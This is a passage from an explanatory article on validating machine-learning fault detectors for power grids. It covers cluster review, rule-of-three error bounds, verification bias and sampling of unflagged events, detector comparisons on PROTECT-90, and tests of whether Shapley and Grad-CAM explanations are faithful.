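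The number of clusters is another weakness. The researchers chose 15 to reflect the diversity of known faults and disturbances, but K-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, so the result is not evidence that the archive contains 15 kinds of event. The algorithm may split a common fault across several clusters and group a rare one with other events. *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) compares K-means with OPTICS, which does not need the number of clusters in advance. OPTICS can also set recordings aside as outliers, which is useful for rare faults.

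In *Unsupervised Event Detection, Clustering, and Use Case Exposition in Micro-PMU Measurements*, Aligholian, Shahsavari and colleagues (2020) clustered events in data from a local distribution grid in Riverside, California. Their algorithm opens a new cluster when an event fits none of the existing ones. They compared its clusters with a reference set that experts had grouped, and then investigated the origin and cause of the events in each important cluster. This investigation takes more work than reading waveforms, but it can connect a pattern to a piece of equipment.

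A cluster can also reflect how or where the recordings were made. The Erlangen researchers acknowledge that differences between recording devices, sensor locations or environmental conditions may have influenced their clusters. They could not check this because RTE's archive does not identify the site or the device.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that an image model treated chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because of text printed on the images. Another model, which detected manufacturing defects, missed 4% of them in the original test images. It missed 26% after the researchers changed the software that resized the images, even though the new images were of better quality. The model had relied partly on fine, high-frequency detail that the new software smoothed away. Clustering grid recordings by frequency could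 fail in the same way if a utility installed recorders with different filters.

Finally, the archive may be missing some faults. Oelhaf and colleagues note in their 2025 review that certain types may never occur while the recorders are running. RTE also selected these recordings from a larger collection by the shape of their waveforms. Even a perfect review of all 15 clusters would therefore not produce a complete list of the faults on the French grid.

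### A procedure for reviewing a pattern

Unlike the Erlangen researchers, a utility that clusters its own archive knows where each recording came from. An analyst should tabulate each cluster by station, recorder model, software version and date before any expert reads a waveform. If 90% of a cluster comes from a recorder model that supplied 10% of the archive, the analyst should suspect the recorder first. The cluster may still reflect a real fault, such as a failing transformer at one substation, so the analyst should look for a recording of the same events by a different device.

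The analyst should also repeat the clustering with different starting points, numbers of clusters and features. *Topological Data Analysis for fault classification on transmission lines*, which also uses RTE field records, applies K-means to features describing the shape of the current signals. A group that appears with both shape and frequency features is less likely to be an artifact of the method.

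Two reviewers then separately label a random sample of recordings from every cluster. The analyst shuffles the samples together so that neither reviewer can tell which recordings the algorithm grouped. The reviewers write down what each waveform suggests before consulting any relay records or crew reports. After they finish, the analyst reveals the clusters and calculates the purity (the share of the most common type) and the lower bound for each cluster.

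A random sample mostly contains typical members of a cluster, so the reviewers should also look for counterexamples to the name they have in mind. Good places to look are the recordings farthest from the cluster's centre, those almost as close to a neighbouring cluster, and those from stations that rarely appear in it. The reviewers should also look outside the cluster. If the proposed name is "tree contact", most of the tree contacts that crews have confirmed should be in that cluster, and if they are scattered over five clusters, the name is wrong. Counterexamples help the reviewers choose a name, but they don't belong in the purity calculation because the reviewers didn't pick them at random.

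The reviewers can then decide what to do with the cluster.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Nearly all sampled recordings share a physical cause, at several sites, and the search found few exceptions | Name the pattern and record the evidence |
| The cluster contains two or more recognisable types | Split it and review each part with a new sample |
| Two clusters have the same cause, and the difference between them does not affect any decision | Merge them |
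| The recordings share a device, a site or a processing error but no physical cause | Reject the pattern as a fault |
| The reviewers disagree or cannot tell | Leave it unnamed until there is better evidence |

A pattern's name should be no more specific than the evidence supports. Waveforms can support the name "one conductor shorted to ground", but "tree contact" also requires reports from crews who saw the trees. A rejected pattern can still help the maintenance department, since a cluster caused by a faulty instrument shows which instrument to repair. Aligholian and colleagues found that their method could reveal deficiencies in the sensors' data reporting.

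### Choosing the next recordings to label

After the first round, some clusters will be clear and others doubtful, so labeling the same number of further cases from each would waste the experts' time. Active learning uses the labels collected so far to choose the next case. A common rule, described in the tutorial *active learning*, is to ask about the recording closest to the boundary between two classes, or the one the model is most uncertain about.

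Some methods for reviewing clusters first choose a group and then sample from it. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* starts with a tree of clusters, in which large groups divide into smaller ones, and looks for a level at which most members of each group share a label. If such groups exist, the number of labels needed depends on the number of groups instead of the number of recordings. *Bounded Expectation of Label Assignment* (2019) describes a similar method that picks the most informative group, requests labels for random members, and adapts the grouping to the labels it receives. When a group seems nearly uniform, the method infers the remaining labels and gives a bound on the confidence in each one. An engineer can then see which labels came from a person and how far to trust the others.

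In their 2026 work on the RTE archive, Oelhaf and colleagues grouped the hand-checked detections by the part of the detector that had triggered them. The fast-reacting part was right in 71 of 80 cases, but the part that handled medium-strength evidence was right in only 14 of 33. If reviewers had time for another 50 recordings, most should come from the second group, where labels would be more useful because they would show which switching operations the detector wrongly flags as faults.

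Cases chosen in this way are harder than average, so a model's score on them will understate its performance on the whole archive. Reviewers therefore need a separate random sample, kept out of training, to measure purity or error rates. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) recommends counting the expert's time as well as the number of labels, and gives the example of saving time by showing experts a tentative machine label to correct. This is a reasonable way to produce training labels quickly, but in the random sample it would show reviewers the model's answer before they had committed to their own.

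## Deciding how many cases to review and what the result proves

If an expert checks seven recordings from a cluster and all seven match its proposed name, the expert can be 95% confident only that at least 65% of the cluster matches. The same calculation applies when reviewers check a model's diagnoses and find no errors. A utility can use it before a review to work out how many cases to check, and afterwards to work out the minimum accuracy that an error-free result supports.

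### The rule of three

Suppose a model is wrong with probability *p* on each case, and reviewers check *n* independent cases. The chance that they find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

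p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers find no errors in n cases, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Finding no errors in 300 cases supports an error rate below about 1%, and finding none in 3,000 supports a rate below about 0.1%. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3. The approximation works well above about 30 cases. With only seven cases, it gives an upper bound of 43%, while the exact bound is 35%.

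The numerator rises to about 4.7 if reviewers find one error, 6.3 if they find two and 7.8 if they find three. One error in 300 cases therefore raises the bound from 1% to 1.6%, and a utility would need about 470 cases to support a 1% bound with one error. The utility should fix the number of cases before the review starts, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if reviewers can keep adding cases until the result looks good.

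In *One-Cycle Fault Classification and Faulted-Line Identification on the PROTECT-90 Dataset*, Abukhousa, Qwbaiban and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to identify which of four line sections had a short circuit, and it was right in all 1,230 test cases. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.24% on its error rate.

The bound on the error rate is looser for any part of the sample than for the whole. The test cases came from PROTECT-90, a public dataset of 9,022 simulated short circuits (Oelhaf, Kordowich et al., 2026). Two of the four line sections each account for only about 15% of the dataset, or roughly 185 of the test cases. For faults on either of those sections, the perfect score shows only that the error rate is unlikely to exceed about 1.6%.

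### When the rule applies

To claim with 95% confidence that software has a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands, developers need to observe 30,000 demands without a failure. This number is valid only if the demands are independent with a constant chance of failure, somebody notices every failure, and future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) wrote *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* partly because developers were calculating such figures from their operating records without checking these conditions.

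Reviewers can easily miss failures. If they recognise only half of a model's errors, finding none in 300 cases supports an upper bound of 2% on the error rate instead of 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked when a drug trial reports no side effects. If reviewers find no errors in 300 cases but mark six as "cannot tell", the cautious approach is to count all six as errors, which raises the bound from 1% to about 3.9%.

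Ladkin and Littlewood insist that "the same distribution" means identical, not merely similar. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode, and stops doing its job, when it receives a specific combination of inputs. Records from normal use would usually not include that combination, so a long history without failures would not reveal this behavior.

The line-identification network achieved its perfect score using 48 voltage and current measurements from eight relay locations. When Abukhousa and colleagues trained it on the 24 voltages alone, its accuracy fell to 53%. Parallel lines end at the same stations, so a fault on either line produces similar voltages there, and only the currents show which line has the fault. With all six measurements from a single location, the network's accuracy was 65%. The 0.24% therefore doesn't apply to a utility that has fewer measurements than the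 simulation provided.

### Ten thousand events a year

Suppose a utility records 10,000 events a year, of which 50 are real faults. Its diagnostic tool catches 95% of the faults and has a false alarm rate of 2%. The average yearly counts are as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault** | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| **No fault** | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| **Total** | 246.5 | 9,753.5 | 10,000 |

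The tool raises about 247 alarms a year, and only 19% of them are real. Fault-free events outnumber faults 199 to 1, so even a 2% false alarm rate produces more false alarms than there are faults. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5%.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the share of faults in the test set. If 5,000 of the 10,000 events were faults, the same tool would raise 4,750 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so 98% of its alarms would be real. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the tool is right on 98.0% of the utility's events, but a tool that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.5%.

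Real faults are also too rare to measure the miss rate quickly. If the tool caught all 50 faults in its first year, the rule of three would support a miss rate below about 6%. Supporting a rate below 1% would take 300 faults without a miss, or six years at 50 faults a year.

### Why checking only the alarms hides the misses

As with the leak and bearing detectors, a utility that investigates only the 247 alarms never sees a missed fault, so the tool appears to have caught every one. If there had been 95 faults that year and the tool had caught half of them, it would still have raised 47.5 correct alarms and about 198 false ones. Those numbers are almost the same as for a tool that caught 95% of 50 faults, so reviewers who looked only at alarms could not tell the two tools apart.

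Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 people who have a scan for cancer, 100 have abnormal results, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the people with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the 40 biopsies represent 400 people, so the scan probably missed about 50 cancers instead of 5. After a similar adjustment for the abnormal scans, the estimated detection rate is only 57%.

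The adjusted figure is unstable because it depends on so few missed cases. Cronin and Vickers calculated that the detection rate would be 77% with two missed cancers among the 40 biopsies and 87% with one, so a single patient out of 500 changes the result by ten percentage points.

The utility faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose reviewers check a random 500 of the 9,753 unflagged events and find no faults. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the fault rate among unflagged events, or about 58 missed faults. With 47.5 faults caught and up to 58 missed, the data support a claim of only about 45% detection. The tool actually catches 95%, but the sample is too small to show this. About 88% of such samples would contain none of the two or three faults the tool missed, so reviewers should expect to find none.

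To guarantee a detection rate of 90%, reviewers would need to find no misses in a sample of about 3,800 unflagged events. (The rule of three gives about 5,500, but it is too cautious when the sample is a large share of the total.) At five minutes per event, this would take more than 300 hours. The sample would also have about a 70% chance of including at least one of the real misses, and so of not meeting this requirement.

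Sampling unflagged cases works much better where faults are common. Oelhaf and colleagues checked 300 recordings from the RTE archive by hand, including some that their detector had rejected. Their published percentages correspond to 141 faults found and 5 missed, which is enough to estimate the detection rate reasonably well. However, the reviewers could see the detector's estimate while they judged each waveform, so they may have agreed with it too readily.

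### Finding the misses

Reviewers can find misses faster by concentrating on unflagged events that look suspicious. Suppose 753 of the unflagged events have some sign of trouble, such as a model score just below the alarm threshold or a voltage dip at a neighbouring station. Reviewers check 300 of these and 200 of the remaining 9,000. Each checked event in the suspicious group then represents about 2.5 events, and each one in the quiet group represents 45. If the only missed fault they find is in the suspicious group, they estimate about 2.5 misses in total. If they ignored the different sampling rates, they would apply a rate of one miss in 500 to all 9,753 events and estimate almost 20.

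In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) use such groups and make suspicious cases within each group more likely to be selected. They tested the method on a model that misread about 1% of handwritten digits. With 100 labels, the average squared error of their estimate was about nine times smaller than with random sampling. The gain depends on the data. With 50 labels on a breast cancer dataset, the improvement was only 1.65-fold. The method in *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) also updates the selection as labels arrive.

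*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that a poor choice of groups wastes effort but doesn't bias the result, because a person makes the final judgement on each sampled case. But every event must have some chance of selection. If reviewers skip the quiet group entirely, they have to assume it contains no faults.

Targeted sampling improves the estimate of missed faults more than it improves the guaranteed upper limit. In the example, even if all 200 events reviewed from the quiet group are clean, there could still be about 135 missed faults among the group's 9,000 events. That limit is worse than the 58 from a simple random sample of 500. Finding one fault in the quiet group would add 45 to the estimate. The method works best when engineers have independent reasons to believe that a fault would almost always leave one of the signs used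 to form the suspicious group.

Later outage records take less work to use, because a utility can search them for all 9,753 unflagged events. An analyst can look for a backup relay that operated, a repair order, or another failure on the same line in the following weeks. Doctors use a similar method when they can't give every patient the best test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had that test. For the other 74, doctors relied on whether signs of a blood clot appeared later.

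The same article warns that checking negative results less thoroughly makes a test look better than it is. On a grid, a temporary fault may cause no outage and need no repair. If the tool misses such a fault, a search of later records would wrongly count its silence as correct. Finding no record is therefore only weak evidence that the tool missed nothing, although a record can prove that it missed a fault.

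A utility can also test the tool by playing simulated or recorded fault signals into its input, which doesn't disturb the grid. Engineers know the right answer for each fault and can test 300 in far less than six years. If the tool catches all 300, the result supports a miss rate below 1% for faults of that kind.

In *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach* (2017), Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues used this approach to test a digital protection system on an experimental loop at a test reactor in Idaho. They took accident sequences from the reactor's risk assessment, simulated the pressure, temperature and flow in each, and fed the resulting signals to the protection system. An automated platform recorded whether the system sent a trip signal. They also varied the timing, the components that failed and the process conditions to avoid repeating a few standard accidents. A utility can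 do something similar by basing its inserted faults on its own fault history, including faint faults. The result still depends on how closely the inserted signals resemble real faults, and inserted faults do not measure the false alarm rate.

### Keeping whole events out of training

The Sydney leak detector's 55,000 leak recordings came from only 87 leaks, and recordings of the same leak could appear in both the training and test sets. If such a network made no errors in testing, the rule of three should use the number of separate leaks in the test set, not the number of recordings.

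In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) examine this problem in bearing diagnosis. Earlier studies found that accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 40–60% when models were tested on bearings absent from training. But holding out some bearings also leaves fewer for training, which could explain part of the drop. Vieira and colleagues therefore trained each model once and changed only the test set.

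One experiment used artificial data for which the best possible accuracy was known to be 90.3%. A logistic regression model, which adds up weighted features, scored higher than this on new samples from bearings in the training set. It could do so only by recognising individual bearings. This flawed test would also have led an engineer to choose that model over a simple decision tree, even though the tree did better on unseen bearings once training included four or more bearings.

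The practice is still widespread. Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025 and found that eight had split their recordings at random, nine had split them by operating condition, such as load, and one did not explain its split. Almost all 18 reported scores above 97%.

In grid recordings, an episode is everything recorded around one short circuit. Researchers usually cut an episode into short windows, and neighbouring windows are nearly identical, so all the windows from one episode should stay together. Oelhaf and colleagues recommend assigning whole episodes to either training or testing in their description of PROTECT-90.

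### Three detectors with nearly the same score

The same research group also tested four fault detectors on all 9,022 PROTECT-90 episodes in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026). Three were learned models. A gradient-boosted tree, which combines many small decision trees, and a logistic regression used 304 features calculated from the waveforms. A convolutional neural network learned its own features directly from the waveforms. The fourth, included for reference, was a simple non-learned detector that responds to imbalance between the currents on the three conductors.

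Each detector analyzed a 20-millisecond window every 2.5 milliseconds. The researchers sorted the windows by whether they ended well before the fault, just before it, at its onset, while it was fully developed or after it had cleared. They tested every episode on models that had not trained on any part of it, and repeated the procedure with three random starting points.

All three learned detectors had an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) above 0.999. A detector scores each window and reports a fault if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but causes more false alarms, and the curve plots the share of faults caught against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a random fault window scores higher than a random fault-free one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

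Vieira and colleagues favour AUC for bearing tests because, unlike accuracy, it does not change with the share of faults in the data. But AUC combines results across all thresholds, and a utility runs its detector at only one. Oelhaf and colleagues therefore allowed each detector false alarms on at most one fault-free window in 1,000, and chose the threshold that missed the fewest developed-fault windows within that limit. They set the thresholds on separate validation episodes, and the average false alarm rates in the final test were just under the limit.

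| Detector | AUC | Developed-fault windows missed | Onset windows missed | False trips per window after clearing | Episodes with a false trip after clearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted tree | 0.99999 | 0.007% | 2.1% | 0.138% | 11.3% |
| Convolutional network | 0.99970 | 0.008% | 10.8% | 0.122% | 12.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.99931 | 1.99% | 29.3% | 0.164% | 16.8% |
| Current-imbalance reference | 0.96966 | 38.3% | 99.97% | 0.161% | 19.1% |

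The logistic regression missed about 280 times as many developed-fault windows as the tree, although their AUC scores differ by only 0.0007. AUC covers every false alarm rate from 0 to 100%, but the budget allows only rates up to 0.1%. A detector could miss every fault at those rates and still have an AUC of 0.999 if it caught every fault at higher rates.

Missing an onset window is less serious, because the window may contain only the first moments of the fault and the detector checks again 2.5 milliseconds later. The tree and the convolutional network detected every eligible fault within 40 milliseconds, while the logistic regression failed to do so in 0.23% of episodes. However, in 11.1% of episodes the logistic regression reported the fault and then stopped while the fault was still active, compared with 0.31% for the tree and 0.17% for the convolutional network.

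The reference detector's poor results don't show that learned models outperform existing relays. A short circuit across all three conductors can leave the currents balanced, and the detector missed 98.6% of the windows in such faults. A real relay combines several protection functions to cover these faults.

The best detector also depends on how many false alarms are allowed. At one per 10,000 windows, the convolutional network missed 0.04% of developed-fault windows and the tree missed 0.2%. At one per 100,000, the tree missed 1.6%, the convolutional network 3.1% and the logistic regression 46%. The comparison at this strictest limit is uncertain because the researchers set each threshold using about 320,000 fault-free windows, and the chosen thresholds allowed only zero to three false alarms among them.

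An average can also hide a high miss rate on the faults that matter most to a particular utility. The logistic regression missed 4.8% of windows in faults between one conductor and the ground, but only 0.2% in faults between two conductors and the ground. PROTECT-90 contains roughly equal numbers of four fault types. If 80% of a utility's faults were between one conductor and the ground, and the other types were equally common, the average miss rate would be about 4% instead of 2%.

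### Windows and episodes

After the fault had cleared, the four detectors raised false trips (signals from the detector, not breaker openings) in only 0.12% to 0.16% of windows, but 11% to 19% of episodes contained at least one. The episode rate better reflects what an operator experiences. A false signal at this stage could look like a second fault just when the operator is deciding whether to re-energise the line.

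A small chance of a false trip in each window adds up over many windows. If the chance is 0.14% in each of 100 independent windows, the chance of at least one false trip is 1 − 0.9986¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Real windows are not independent, because each shares seven-eighths of its samples with the next, and one lingering disturbance can cause false trips in several consecutive windows. A validation report therefore has to count episodes directly, because the episode rate cannot be calculated from the window rate alone.

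Stricter budgets reduce these nuisance signals but increase misses. When Oelhaf and colleagues cut the budget by a factor of ten, the share of episodes with a false trip after clearing fell from 11.3% to 1.6% for the tree and from 12.7% to 2.1% for the convolutional network.

At the tree's rate of 11.3%, the utility with 50 faults would get about six nuisance signals a year. That figure covers only the aftermath of real faults. Every PROTECT-90 episode contains a short circuit, so the assessment provides no false alarm rate for the utility's 9,950 fault-free events. Those would include switching operations and newly energised transformers, which briefly draw large, distorted currents. Oelhaf and colleagues acknowledge that switching and energisation need separate tests because the tree and the logistic regression use sudden changes and high-frequency energy as features.

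Recordings from a working grid suggest that this gap matters. In the hand-checked RTE sample, the rule-based detector reported a fault in 24% of the fault-free recordings, mostly because switching and other brief disturbances resembled faults. This figure does not predict how often the learned models would raise false alarms, because the detector was different and RTE had selected the recordings by their waveforms. But a utility that expected one false alarm in 1,000 because of the PROTECT-90 budget would be relying on a test that contained none of these disturbances.

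The simulation also assumed perfect, synchronised measurements from all eight locations and left out current transformers, which scale down line current for relays and can distort it during a severe fault. It limited fault resistance to 10 ohms, and all three learned detectors missed more developed-fault windows in the highest-resistance quarter of episodes than in any other quarter. The simulation did not test faults with much higher resistance, such as a conductor lying on dry ground.

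### What no sample can settle

A review cannot measure how a tool handles a fault type missing from the sample. Suppose a utility has records of 300 real faults from six years, and none involved a particular kind of cable failure. By the rule of three, that failure could still account for up to 1% of faults, or one every two years. Engineers have to list such faults from their knowledge of the equipment and test the tool on them with inserted signals.

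A sample also reflects the network it was recorded on. New solar and wind plants can reduce the current that flows into a short circuit. In the PROTECT-90 assessment, the logistic regression missed 4.7% of developed-fault windows in the fifth of episodes with the weakest current, compared with 1.1% in the fifth with the strongest. The tree showed no such trend. Engineers therefore can't assume that a change in the network will or won't hurt a particular model, and they need new evidence to support old results after a major change. Monitoring in service can help show when that evidence is needed.

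More cases add little evidence if they share a cause. Suppose 300 clean cases come from 30 storms, with ten faults in each, and the tool's errors tend to occur together within a storm. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 cases count as about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1% to about 5.5%. A utility with no past errors to analyse cannot estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count each storm as one case, which raises the bound to about 10%.

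Splitting data by episode doesn't remove this kind of dependence. All 9,022 PROTECT-90 episodes come from variations of one simulated network, so they amount to a single sample for an engineer who wants to know how a detector would perform on other networks.

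## Checking whether an explanation is true

A model can score well on a test by relying on something that all the test cases share, such as a quirk of one simulated network. Engineers cannot detect this from the model's error rate, but they might from an explanation of its output, and could then correct the flaw before using the model elsewhere. This works only if the explanation describes the model correctly, which an expert cannot judge just by looking at the explanation.

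### Three questions with separate answers

Reviewers must check separately whether an explanation is faithful to the model, whether it matches the physics of the fault, and whether an expert finds it plausible, because an explanation can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

| Example | Faithful? | Matches the physics? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The display highlights a real voltage collapse, but the model responded to a quirk of the recorder | No | Yes | Yes |
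| The display highlights an ID tag printed on a damaged insulator, and the model did use the tag | Yes | No | No |
| The display highlights lightning nearby, and the model did use it, but a falling tree caused the fault | Yes | No | Yes |
| The display highlights a temperature that the model used and the fault really changed, but that operators never check for this fault | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |

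An explanation that is faithful to the AI model but contradicts the physics is useful because it exposes a flaw in the model. If the explanation matches the physics but is unfaithful, it hides the flaw and may win the expert's trust. Reviewers need to test the AI model to check faithfulness, use crew reports or a physical model of the plant to check the physics, and ask experts to judge plausibility.

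### How Shapley values divide the credit

An attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the model's output. A common way to calculate the shares comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the inputs and the payoff is the output. The Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

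F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out *i*. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the model's expected output when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. The second bracket is the change in expected output when *i* is added to S. A Shapley value is therefore the average change an input makes to the expected output when inputs are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

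Suppose a model estimates the probability of a fault from one current sensor and one voltage sensor. Its output is 0.1 with neither reading, 0.5 with current alone, 0.3 with voltage alone and 0.9 with both.

| Order of arrival | Current adds | Voltage adds |
|---|---|---|
| Current, then voltage | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Voltage, then current | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | **0.5** | **0.3** |

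The two contributions add up to 0.8, the difference between the full output of 0.9 and the baseline of 0.1. This property is called efficiency. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) explain in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* that the Shapley value is the only attribution method with efficiency and three other properties: inputs with identical effects receive equal credit, an input with no effect receives none, and the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions.

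The number of subsets doubles with each added input. Two sensors require four outputs, but 30 require more than a billion. Software such as SHAP therefore usually estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

### The trouble with correlated sensors

Suppose the utility installs a second current sensor on the same conductor, which always gives the same reading as the first, and trains a model that needs only one of the two. The outputs are still 0.5 with one or both current sensors and 0.9 once voltage is added. Voltage now receives 0.33 and each current sensor 0.23. Voltage therefore appears to be the most important input, although the fault is the same and current previously received 0.5 and voltage 0.3.

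Correlation between inputs also distorts the calculation. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with a reading from other recordings. It may then combine a fault current on one sensor with a normal current on a duplicate sensor. The training data contained no such combination, so the model's output for it may be meaningless, but the average still includes that output.

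Zhou and colleagues use Owen values, which reduce the problem by dividing the credit first among groups of inputs and then within each group. If the two current sensors form a group, voltage receives 0.3 and the group receives 0.5, which is split into 0.25 for each sensor. The result depends on the grouping, and Zhou and colleagues found that common ways of dividing an image into groups give inconsistent attributions. Engineers can group grid measurements by location or by physical quantity, but they should choose the grouping before they see the results.

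### Other forms of explanation

A heat map colours the parts of an image or waveform that contributed most to the output. Grad-CAM, a common method for image models, usually calculates the map from the network's last convolutional layer, which has a lower resolution than the image. The map can therefore cover the right area without showing which detail in that area affected the output.

Graph explanations pick out the lines and measurements that contributed most to the output of a model that treats a grid as a network of stations joined by lines. In *Toward Explainable GNN-Based Dynamic Stability Assessment via Joint Feature Attribution*, Sadric and Schäfer argue that grid operators need explanations covering each station's state, the lines' properties and overall operating conditions, and that existing graph methods were not designed to provide them.

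A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model might have reported no fault if the voltage on conductor A had stayed above 80% of normal. Engineers can check this by giving the model the altered recording. However, many changes may have the same effect, and some are physically impossible, such as a normal voltage right next to a short circuit.

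A language model can also turn attributions into sentences. Text is the easiest form to read, but the extra step can introduce errors. The model may misstate the attributions or add a cause they don't support.

### Five tests of faithfulness

| Test | Result to expect from a faithful explanation | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or alter the highlighted input | The output changes more than when other inputs are altered | The altered case may be unlike anything in training, or a correlated sensor may fill the gap |
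| Retrain the model without that input | Accuracy falls | The new model may learn to use other inputs |
| Replace the model's learned weights with random ones | The explanation changes greatly | A method can pass and still describe the trained model badly |
| Repeat with a little noise | The explanation hardly changes if the output hardly changes | A wrong explanation can be perfectly stable |
| Compare several explanation methods | The methods broadly agree | They may share a flaw |

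Replacing a model's trained weights with random numbers exposes heat maps that only trace the shape of the input. A map that highlights the tallest spike in a waveform will look convincing to an engineer whatever the model has learned. If the map still highlights the same spike with random weights, it carries no information about the trained model.

The most common test is to remove inputs and see whether the output changes. *GInX-Eval* (2023) explains the test's main weakness: an input with parts removed can lie outside the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone. The risk is greater for graphs, where a line is either present or absent.

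Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, tried to limit this distortion when they tested a model that diagnoses abnormal events in a simulated nuclear plant. They replaced each reading with its value in normal operation at the same moment, rather than deleting it. They did this for the ten most relevant of the plant's 391 parameters, one after another, and measured the area under the performance curve. A smaller area means the explanation method found inputs that mattered more.

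Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network's layers, did best with the lowest score, 9.38. Grad-CAM scored 9.60 and a simple gradient map 9.96. A model whose performance didn't drop would score about 10, so removing the ten parameters LRP chose reduced performance by about 6% on average. The remaining parameters could probably make up for most of the loss, since many readings in a plant rise and fall together. The test ranks the three methods but does not show that LRP found everything the model used.

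### Altering one phase of a force curve

*Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues, 2025) compared attributions with both retrained models and experts' opinions. It examined crimping, in which a press squeezes a metal terminal onto a wire while a sensor records the force throughout the stroke. The researchers made 1,617 connections, of which 805 were good, 515 had missing wire strands and 297 had insulation caught in the crimp. Their model classified 95.9% of 324 test curves correctly.

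Each curve has four phases: centring, rolling in, compression and springback. The researchers blanked out one, two or three phases at a time, which gives 14 combinations. They did this in three different ways and trained a new model each time, for a total of 42 models.

| Phases altered | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 0.959 |
| Centring | 0.948–0.954 |
| Rolling in | 0.954 |
| Compression | 0.861 |
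| Springback | 0.954 |
| Compression and springback | 0.790–0.806 |
| All except compression | 0.904–0.917 |

Compression matters most. Altering it caused 32 more errors on the test curves, while altering the rolling-in or springback phase caused only two. Springback also matters, since losing it along with compression lowered performance by 5 to 7 percentage points more than losing compression alone. The model depends on the information in springback only when compression is missing, so testing one phase at a time would not reveal its importance.

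The attributions seem to contradict these results. For missing strands, the rolling-in phase had the highest average Shapley value, at 0.00196 per data point against 0.00168 for compression, yet altering it barely reduced performance, possibly because the retrained model used the same information from elsewhere in the data. Retraining shows what information the data contain, which can differ from what the original model used.

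The other reason is that the display ranks phases by their average Shapley value per point. Shapley values are additive, so a phase's contribution is the sum of the values for its points. Compression has 195 points and rolling in has 75, which gives totals of about 0.33 and 0.15. Ranking by these totals puts compression first, which agrees with the retraining test. A display that ranks phases by their average per point can therefore direct an operator to the wrong phase even when every Shapley value is correct.

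Hofmann and colleagues also asked two process experts to rate each phase from 0 to 3. For missing strands, both gave compression a 3 because fewer strands need less force, and the display also highlighted compression. But the researchers had scaled the curves to a fixed range before training. If they scaled each curve separately, as their description suggests, every curve had the same peak, and the model could not have used a lower peak to detect missing strands. It would then have relied on compression for a different reason than the experts gave.

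For trapped insulation, the experts scored "rolling in" 3 and 2, and "springback" 0. The display emphasised compression and gave some weight to springback. The researchers still concluded that the experts and the display agreed overall, partly because the effect can appear in either of the two middle phases. Reviewers can avoid such generous readings by deciding what counts as agreement before they see the display.

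### Heat maps that point to the wrong part of an insulator

Experts cannot study a heat map for every image when drones photograph thousands of insulators. *Automated processing of eXplainable Artificial Intelligence outputs in deep learning models* (Floreale, Baraldi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second program, trained to find unusual heat maps and send only those images to a person.

The researchers used photographs of 13,336 healthy insulator shells, 2,564 with flashover damage (burns from an electric arc) and 1,204 broken ones. Two image classifiers each reached about 91% accuracy. The researchers made a Grad-CAM heat map for each image and trained an anomaly detector for each fault class. Each detector was trained to place the heat maps of correctly classified images close together and those of misclassified images far from that group. A heat map beyond a set distance from the group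 triggered a review.

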